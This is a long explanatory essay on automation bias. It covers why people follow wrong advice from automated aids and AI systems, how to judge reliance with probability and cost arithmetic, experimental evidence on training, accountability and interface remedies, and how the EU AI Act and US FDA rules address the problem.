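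Suppose an operator would be right 85 times in 100 without an aid, but always follows one that is right 94 times in 100. Following the aid results in nine fewer mistakes per 100 decisions. An experimenter who looked only at the six wrong cues would record an error rate of 100 percent and might call the operator badly biased. Most error rates in the experiments come from wrong cues alone, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that people trust an aid too much.

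Guo, Wu and colleagues make a related criticism in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). People don't know at the time whether an AI's advice is right, yet researchers often call their reliance appropriate if they follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with someone who makes the best possible use of the same information.

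A person can make fewer commission errors and still make worse decisions overall. For example, a person and an AI might disagree on 100 two-way choices, with the AI right on 70 of them. If the person can't tell the good advice from the bad, they do best by always following the AI, which gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If they instead follow it in 70 cases picked at random, they will accept only about 21 wrong recommendations, but they will also reject about 21 correct ones and end up with about 58 right answers.

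Someone who followed the AI in exactly the 70 cases where it was right would rely on it as often as the random follower but get all 100 cases right. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish between the loss caused by following advice too often or too seldom and the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Their method requires people to judge each case before seeing the advice, so it isn't suited to measuring blinding.

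### When two sources disagree

Contrary evidence lets a person tell good advice from bad, and its value depends on how reliable it is. Suppose one of an airplane's two engines has failed, and each was equally likely to fail. The aid indicates engine 1, but a gauge indicates engine 2. The aid is right with probability *a* and the gauge with probability *g*, whichever engine has failed, and their errors are independent.

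Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the sources is right. The probability that the aid is right and the gauge wrong is *a*(1 − *g*). The probability that the gauge is right and the aid wrong is *g*(1 − *a*). The chance that the aid is right, given that they disagree, is the first of these divided by their sum:

chance that the aid is right = *a*(1 − *g*) / [*a*(1 − *g*) + *g*(1 − *a*)]

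Suppose an aid that is right 94 percent of the time disagrees with a gauge. If the gauge is right 99 percent of the time, the chance that the aid is right is 0.0094 / (0.0094 + 0.0594), or about 14 percent, so following it is a mistake. If the gauge is right only 80 percent of the time, the chance is 0.188 / (0.188 + 0.048), or about 80 percent, so following it is sensible.

Under these assumptions, the more reliable source is always the better bet, so a pilot doesn't need to do this arithmetic in the cockpit, only to know which source that is. When Skitka told students how reliable each source was, most of them picked the more reliable one.

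Several less accurate gauges can together outweigh a more accurate aid. If two independent gauges, each right 80 percent of the time, both contradict an aid that is right 94 percent of the time, the chance that the aid is right falls to just under 50 percent. With three such gauges, it falls to about 20 percent. The pilots who saw the false fire message had five other indicators to consult. But indicators may share a sensor or a power supply, and then five normal readings are weaker evidence than five independent ones.

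Agreement is also less reassuring when the sources share errors. If the 94 percent aid and the 80 percent gauge err independently and agree, the chance that they are right is about 98 percent. If the gauge is wrong every time the aid is, that chance is 93 percent, so agreement adds no confidence beyond the aid's own 94 percent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that people who mistake related signals for independent ones can make worse decisions with an informative AI signal than without it.

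### Rare events and unequal costs

Fires are rare, so the assumption of equal odds doesn't hold for a fire warning. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) illustrates the problem with an airport scanner that detects 95 percent of threats and correctly clears 95 percent of harmless bags. If one bag in 100 contains a threat, the scanner gives 95 true alarms and 495 false ones for every 10,000 bags. Only 16 percent of its alarms are true, although it is right about 95 percent of all bags.

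An officer who hears the alarm needs to know the 16 percent figure, which researchers call the positive predictive value. The same problem affects collision warnings in cars, according to *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft.

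People find it hard to work out predictive values themselves. In an experiment with 60 participants, Du and colleagues found that those told either an aid's predictive values or its overall accuracy relied on it more appropriately than those told what share of threats it detected and what share of harmless cases it cleared.

The harm each possible mistake could do matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of an airplane's engine fire warnings are true, and that the gauges look normal in 5 percent of real fires and 95 percent of false alarms. After a warning with normal gauges, the chance of a fire is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.38), or about 7 percent. The pilot can carry on as before, reduce power on that engine and watch the gauges, or shut it down.

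| Action | Cost if there is a fire | Cost if there is no fire | Average cost on the warning alone | Average cost once the gauges look normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 200 | 0 | 120 | 15 |
| Reduce power and watch | 40 | 1 | 24 | 4 |
| Shut down | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the pilot has only the warning to go on, shutting down the engine does the least harm on average. Once the pilot has seen that the gauges are normal, reducing power and monitoring the engine is much better than shutting it down. It is also better than ignoring the warning, because a 7 percent chance of fire still justifies a small precaution.

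The best choice depends heavily on how dangerous a short delay is. If carrying on and reducing power each led to a loss of 400 in a real fire, their average losses when the gauges read normal would be about 29 and 30, and shutting down would be best. So a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may have weighed the evidence correctly but overestimated the danger of a delay.

A conclusive check is worth making if the chance that the cue is wrong, multiplied by the loss from acting on a wrong cue, is greater than what is lost by checking. In the experiment in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, 72 students saw a blurry picture for one second, along with a cue about whether it contained the number 3. They could check the cue by giving up two points to see the picture for another three seconds.

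Students gained ten points for a correct decision and lost ten for a wrong one. A second look took two points off their score. For a student with no opinion of their own, a conclusive second look was worth four points if the cue was right 80 percent of the time, and less than the two-point deduction if the cue was right more than 90 percent of the time.

The points were the same whether the researchers called the task cancer screening or tissue sorting. But among students whose system was prone to false alarms, those told it was cancer screening checked far more. The abstract reports more checking under the cancer label with all the systems, but the detailed results show a difference only with this one. If only the points mattered, at least one of these groups was checking too much or too little.

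### Where the objection holds

Following the aid against the gauges was not reasonable in Skitka's flight task, because the students knew that the gauges were never wrong. When *g* is 1, the formula puts the aid's chance of being right in a disagreement at zero, however good its record. A student might be excused for skipping a check if it wasn't worth the attention it took from steering, but not for reading a gauge and following the aid anyway.

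The case for following the machine is also weak in the spacecraft simulation, where the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis and checking them took little effort compared with the consequences of a wrong repair.

The defense is much stronger for a pilot who feels a shudder that might mean ice on the tail, or a doctor who sees a faint shadow on a scan. Their contrary evidence might be less reliable than the machine, and they have no easy way to find out how reliable either is, so it would be unfair to judge them as if they knew.

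The false fire message falls between these extremes. Five normal indicators are strong evidence against a fire, and the pilots later said the message alone didn't justify a shutdown. But we can't calculate how large their mistake was without knowing how often such messages are false and how much harm a minute's delay could do.

### How much checking is enough?

A similar dispute concerns operators who miss the failures of a reliable automatic system. Researchers had called such operators complacent. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that this blamed the operator "for failure to detect signals" when the fault might lie in the system's design. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the passage.

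An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time. The best plan is to look most often at the displays where failures are common or serious, and rarely at those that hardly ever matter. Even an operator who follows this plan perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails, so a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator checked too little. To prove that, researchers have to compare how often the operator looked with how often they should have. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) report in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* that Moray and Inagaki therefore wanted researchers to judge operators mainly by how they divide their attention.

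*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts such a comparison for a simulated flight. In its model, the best checking strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, participants with constantly reliable automation had a more costly strategy than the others. This is the right kind of evidence, but it depends on the costs the researchers assumed. In general, a check is worth less when failures are rarer.

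Counting only the failures that people detect can also make a good aid look harmful. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo with aids that were 87, 98 and 99.7 percent reliable. With more reliable aids, participants monitored the displays less closely and detected fewer of the failures the aid missed. These are omission errors, but the reasoning applies to commission errors too. In a 2007 review of 22 studies, Wickens and Dixon found that the human and the machine together performed better as the machine became more reliable. People caught a smaller share of the machine's mistakes, but it made fewer of them.

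Below a reliability of about 70 percent (95 percent confidence interval 65 to 75), people in those studies did worse with the aid than without it. One reason is that they don't always give up on a poor aid. Wickens and Colcombe write that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75 percent reliable, even when they would do better without it. In this range, sensible trust in a good machine no longer explains why people follow it.

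How reliable an aid must be before people should follow it depends on how well they do the job alone. If an aid is right 70 percent of the time, someone who is right 80 percent of the time should usually overrule it, but someone who is right only 55 percent of the time should usually follow it.

### What false alarms do to compliance

Frequent false alarms can make people slow to respond to true ones. Designers usually make alarms sensitive because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. This makes false alarms more common, and people learn to expect them. In extreme cases, operators stop responding to the alarm altogether, according to Onnasch and colleagues.

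Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a steering task while watching a display of nearby aircraft for possible collisions. In the first experiment, the system gave ten false alerts and missed ten conflicts among 80 aircraft. In the second, a more sensitive setting led to 16 false alerts and four misses. The share of alerts that were true fell from 78 to 72 percent, and the pilots complied less. But they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better, so lower compliance doesn't always hurt performance.

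People are less likely to ignore a poor alarm if they can check it, as the students in the chemical plant simulation did. Checking protects against commission errors but takes time from other work.

### Rejecting correct advice

Rejecting correct advice can do as much harm as accepting wrong advice, though researchers have studied it less, according to *The Decision to Verify* (2026). This mistake is often called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) defines it as rejecting a machine's recommendations in favor of one's own judgment, which can happen even when people have evidence that the machine is more reliable.

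They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The public sample came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an airplane's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. To measure errors, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

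The public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0 percent of 1,592 trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent of 516. These totals include trials with correct advice, in which a commission error was impossible. After adjustment for practice scores and other differences, the public followed wrong advice an estimated 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent.

The researchers classified 45.1 percent of the public's trials and 44.4 percent of the cadets' as rejections of correct advice, and concluded that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The true gap is probably much smaller. The advice was right about half the time, so these figures would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. In many of those trials, people had probably already given the right answer, so they had nothing to reject.

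The cadets were right in 77 percent of their practice rounds. If their first answers in the experiment were equally accurate, they already agreed with the advice in about 200 of the 229 cases recorded as rejections. That leaves about 30 real rejections, compared with 20 commission errors.

Even participants who really did reject the aid's advice were not clearly wrong to do so in this experiment. In a two-way choice, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so anyone who could identify the airplanes better than chance was better off ignoring it. However, participants couldn't easily have known this, and the researchers described some of the aids as extensively tested.

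The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the young public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took the survey three years after the public sample did, and differed from it in many other ways.

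Goddard's experiment with family doctors gives a more convincing example of the opposite mistake. Based on the published rates, the doctors seem to have kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in about 110 cases, and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in about 27.

If the doctors had always followed the advice, they would have been right in 70 percent of cases instead of 58.3 percent. They would also have changed about 79 correct answers to wrong ones, instead of 27. Always following the advice would therefore have improved prescribing in that experiment despite causing more of these negative consultations, although the doctors might not have known how accurate the advice was.

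Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) studied how radiologists combine their own information with an AI's predictions, such as the probability of pneumonia, and found that the predictions did not improve performance on average. According to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked how much the AI's information overlapped with their own.

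The radiologists knew that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that findings it rated at 80 percent were present about 80 percent of the time. Many still replaced the AI's confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements, according to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

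This does not necessarily contradict Dratsch's experiment, in which wrong suggestions badly misled radiologists. Dratsch's radiologists saw a ready-made category, while Agarwal's saw a probability that they had to combine with their own view. People can also underuse advice on average and still follow it in the cases where it is wrong.

Radiologists also differ in how much they rely on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines records from routine use of an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. After five years with the system, some radiologists still accepted its findings much more readily than others. This difference doesn't show who was right, but if the radiologists saw similar patients, some of them must have relied on the AI too much or too little.

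## What reduces commission errors?

In experiments, people followed fewer wrong cues after learning about commission errors, after seeing an aid give a false diagnosis, and when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. None of these measures eliminated the error, and telling people to check did not clearly help on its own. Most of the measures tested counter blinding by getting people to look at the contrary evidence. Researchers know much less about what helps someone who has taken in that evidence and still believes the machine.

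### Teaching people about the error

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested several measures at once on 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. The students did the flight task described earlier, in which the gauges and map were always accurate and the aid gave six wrong recommendations.

The students had one of three kinds of training. Trainers told one group that they could check the aid's recommendations against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they must. They told the third group that they must check too, but also explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, that this leads to omission and commission errors, and that they could avoid these errors by checking.

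| Training | Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Told that they must check, and taught about the errors | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Skitka reports that the students who learned about the errors made fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. They made about a third fewer than the students with normal training, which is a convincing difference. The evidence that they did better than the students who were only ordered to check is weaker. If each kind of training went to 32 crews (counting a student alone as a crew), the published figures imply that chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Both of these groups had the order, so only this gap measures what the explanation added. The order and the explanation together therefore worked better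 than permission to check, but it is unclear how much the explanation contributed.

Even the best-trained students followed 43 percent of the wrong recommendations. Training made no difference to omission errors, although the lesson covered both kinds of error. This may be because seeing a recommendation can prompt people to remember the lesson, but they have no such prompt when the system misses a problem.

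Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is true if preventing the bias means eliminating it, but a training session that removes a third of the errors costs little and seems well worth having.

For half of the students, the aid also displayed the word "Verify" with every recommendation, right or wrong. This had no effect on their errors. The word didn't indicate which recommendations to check, and people easily stop noticing a label that is always there.

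A second crew member made no difference either. In the pairs, one student steered and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch the gauges and map and worked through 75 multiplication problems. Each student may have left the watching to the other, which would offset the benefit of having two people to spot mistakes. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The multiplication may also have kept the second student from watching, though real copilots have other work to do as well.

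NASA ran a parallel study with pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in its two-person crews. No pilots in that study flew alone, so the results can't show whether the second pilot prevented some of the errors.

### Practice with an aid that fails

People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from hearing that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 23 engineering students, using the AutoCAMS spacecraft simulation. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. About half also had practice in which the aid twice raised no alarm when something had broken.

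This practice helped students catch the kind of failure they had practiced on. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 18 percent of the students with practice overlooked the fault, compared with 80 percent of the others. But when the aid later gave a false diagnosis, 74 percent of all the students followed it, and the two groups did equally badly. The practice seems to have taught students that the aid could miss a fault, but not that it could misidentify one.

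That conclusion is weaker because every student had met two missed alarms during the test by the time the false diagnosis appeared, so the groups' experience no longer differed much. However, the students with practice hadn't checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly earlier in the test either. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, when the aid was still working perfectly.

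Manzey, Bahner and Hueper tried the opposite kind of practice in an earlier experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarize. Students whose aid gave false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when no alarm had sounded. Reichenbach and colleagues similarly found that an early false diagnosis cut the share of students who followed a later one from 20.4 to 4.5 percent. Trainers who want to reduce commission errors should therefore include wrong diagnoses in the practice, since practice with missed alarms has a different effect.

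Practice of this kind counteracts blinding. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the students who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings for the earlier faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed, so opening more would not have prevented their error.

The extra vigilance takes effort, too. Students who had practiced with missed alarms opened about 19 readings a minute while nothing was wrong, compared with 14 for the others. Training that includes too many failures may also make people distrust a good aid and reject its correct advice. These students took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment can't show whether the lesson lasts. Airline pilots could repeat the training when they return to the simulator, but most people who use a chatbot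 at work have no similar opportunity.

### Accountability for accuracy

Another experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 tested accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's performance to someone else. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, participants made fewer commission and omission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Being accountable for their steering did not help. So pressure to do well isn't enough, and when it applies to another part of the job, it may even draw attention away from checking the automated cues.

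The timing of accountability also matters. People who know beforehand that they will have to explain a decision have a reason to look for evidence against it, while those who find out afterwards can only defend what they did.

Many workplaces hold people accountable in a way that encourages them to follow automated advice. If a doctor must write a justification for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting it, disagreeing takes more effort and carries more risk. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people in such jobs may gradually stop challenging the system even when they have good reasons to. The prescribing software in the experiment with medical students had a small version of this feature. An employer could require a reason in both cases, but then staff would have to explain every correct cue they followed, and would probably start copying and pasting their explanations.

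In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, payment and immediate feedback made people reject more of ChatGPT's wrong answers. This is hard to copy at work, where people may not learn the right answer for months.

### Making the contrary evidence harder to miss

If people overlook the contrary evidence, designers can put it next to the cue. Skitka's questionnaires showed the two together, along with the reliability of each source, and most students chose sensibly. However, a panel is much harder to read during an emergency than a questionnaire is.

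Jovchevski and colleagues describe a more active version, which Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed in 2025 and called "designing for defeaters". A defeater is a signal, built into the decision aid, that draws attention to a possible flaw in its advice. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion. For example, if an aid diagnoses condition A from a scan, the screen might also display laboratory results more typical of condition B. In the engine fire example, the warning might appear with the five normal indicators.

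Jovchevski and colleagues argue for rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias but report no experiment. They acknowledge that too many defeaters could overload people, who might then ignore or dismiss them. Also, an aid that can find evidence against its own diagnosis could usually use that evidence to improve the diagnosis. Defeaters therefore seem most useful when they draw on a source the aid doesn't use, or when the person knows something that helps settle the conflict. Defeaters are also automated cues, so a wrong one could lead someone to reject good advice.

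Designers can also display information without a recommendation, but the experiments on icing and targeting gave mixed results on whether this makes wrong cues less harmful.

A third option is to ask people for a decision before showing them the advice, so that they look at the evidence before the advice can influence them. In research described by Columbia University, people deferred less to an AI if they had formed their own view first.

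Deciding before seeing the advice gives much less protection against persuasion. Goddard's family doctors and the students who argued with a chatbot all did this, and many still gave up correct answers. Someone who has committed to an answer may also keep it when it is wrong. Goddard's doctors often did, but we can't tell whether deciding first was the cause, because the experiment had no group that saw the advice first.

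The method also takes time, because the person has to do the whole job before getting any help. A hospital that bought an AI system to read scans faster would lose much of that benefit. And the method can't work for alarms, because people have no reason to start a diagnosis until the alarm sounds, as when a pilot gets an engine fire warning.

### Giving people a reason to doubt the cue

Pilots who believe the computer even after seeing normal gauges need a reason to doubt it in that particular case. A display of the aid's confidence can provide one. In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, pilots who saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence stalled less often than pilots who did not. The accuracy ratings and warning lights in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1 also helped physicians. Unlike Skitka's "Verify" label, these signals could vary from one piece of advice to the next,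 so they gave people some idea of which advice to check more carefully.

Displaying a system's confidence helps only if that confidence is low when the system is wrong. If it is high, displaying it will make people more likely to follow the wrong advice. The benefit also shrinks if low-confidence signals appear too often, because people learn to ignore them or start to doubt correct advice.

The other type of defeater that Veluwenkamp and Buijsman describe, the undercutting defeater, works in a similar way. It gives a reason to doubt the data behind a cue without pointing to a different answer. If the TWA pilots had known how often their stall sensor had malfunctioned, they would have had a specific reason to trust the airspeed over the shaking control column. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to automation bias, but an undercutting defeater seems more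 promising for someone who knows the contrary evidence and discounts it, because it addresses the belief that keeps the person from accepting that evidence.

Explanations are the most popular remedy for misplaced trust in AI, but the results have been disappointing. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make people more willing to accept a system, but often don't make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Vered and colleagues found that explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them accept more.

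A wrong answer with a reason attached is usually more convincing than a wrong answer alone, so an explanation protects people only if it gives them something they can check. For example, a pilot can check "sensor 2 reads 400 degrees" by looking at a particular gauge, but has to trust the computer that "the pattern matches previous fires."

Romeo and Conti similarly recommend explanations that encourage people to verify the advice themselves. They report that people who put more effort into verification are less complacent about wrong recommendations. They also summarize an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people trust a system too much when its output is difficult to verify. Designers should therefore make each check easy while encouraging people to check more often.

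Romeo and Conti left out conference papers and preprints, where computer scientists publish much of their research on how people use AI. The 35 studies also covered very different tasks and explanations. Their review is good evidence that explanations are unreliable as a general remedy, but an explanation that makes a specific check easier could still work well.

### Machines that ask questions

A reflection machine is a program that asks the user questions about a recommendation instead of giving one. Haselager and colleagues (2024) proposed using it for medical decisions, and Jovchevski and colleagues discuss their proposal. Before a doctor acts on an aid's diagnosis, the reflection machine might ask why the aid reached it, what else could explain the symptoms and whether something about this patient is unusual. It might also point out data that don't fit the diagnosis.

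The questions could help with both causes of the error. A doctor who has to name another possible diagnosis may go back to the patient's record and find a result they had missed. A doctor who knows about the result but has dismissed it will have to state the reason, and may notice that it is weak.

People might defer to the reflection machine as well. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this risk is smaller because a reflection machine only asks questions and doesn't present facts that users could wrongly accept. Their argument applies to open questions such as "What else could this be?" but not to a machine that also points out inconsistent data, which is one of their own examples. If such a machine flags nothing, a doctor could assume that nothing is wrong and make an omission error.

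They concede that people may come to answer the questions mechanically, as they do with many checklists. They propose a machine that asks unpredictable follow-up questions and responds to the content of the answers, perhaps with the help of a language model. Over a long period, though, the user and the machine might adapt to each other until the questions became easy to answer. Reflection also takes time, so the method suits a tumor diagnosis much better than a warning during takeoff.

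Researchers are exploring reflection machines in medicine and public safety. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work suggesting that these machines can make people think more critically, but they report no trial in which one reduced commission errors. Skitka's "Verify" label had no effect, so it would be unwise to assume, without testing, that a longer and more intelligent prompt will work.

### What the law requires

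The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act originally applied this requirement to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

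In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They point out that it places the duty to address this bias on the provider, although many of the causes lie with the deployer, the organization that uses the system. A software company can change the display and the instructions, but it can't control how many cases a hospital gives each radiologist, how tired the radiologists are, or what happens to those who disagree with the software.

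Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly share the duty to raise awareness of it, at least for the causes they control.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider shouldn't be able to comply with Article 14 just by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, because the article also requires oversight to be effective. The experiments support them. Bahner and colleagues warned every student that the aid could fail, and most still followed its false diagnosis. Flawed advice also lowered the scores of the Pakistani physicians, despite their training in AI. Skitka's training is the best evidence that awareness helps at all, but it combined the lesson with an order to check.

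A provider that wants to avoid blame for automation bias might also display so many warnings that people reject correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the deployer and the people affected by the decisions would bear the consequences of these mistakes, while the provider would have complied with the law.

Inadequate awareness will be hard to prove in court. A single wrong decision doesn't establish a bias, and it may not even be clear that the decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider promises to select women at no less than 80 percent of the rate for men. If the software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the rate for women is only 75 percent of the rate for men. Yet an employer could reasonably decide that a difference of one person isn't evidence of unfairness.

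They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the training materials and the times recorded for each decision. Those times would show if an overseer approved a case every few seconds, but probably not if the overseer looked at the evidence without taking it in, because the AutoCAMS students who followed a false diagnosis after opening the readings had worked at their normal pace.

US law deals with the problem in medicine through an exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the Food and Drug Administration warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer or a decision is urgent. In January 2026 the agency relaxed the guidance for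 some software that gives a single recommendation.

Unlike awareness alone, this requirement makes verification possible, but clinicians still have to do the checking and accept what they find. In the prescribing experiment, nearly half of the students who opened the relevant page of the drug reference withheld the safe medicine anyway.

Neither law requires anyone to measure how often overseers follow wrong output. A hospital could find out by planting a few wrong recommendations in a simulation and counting how many its staff accept. Laux and Ruschemeier think that reconstructing a case this way after something goes wrong would probably cost too much, but that standardized tests could eventually make it cheaper. A hospital that ran such a test before using a system would also learn whether its training had worked.
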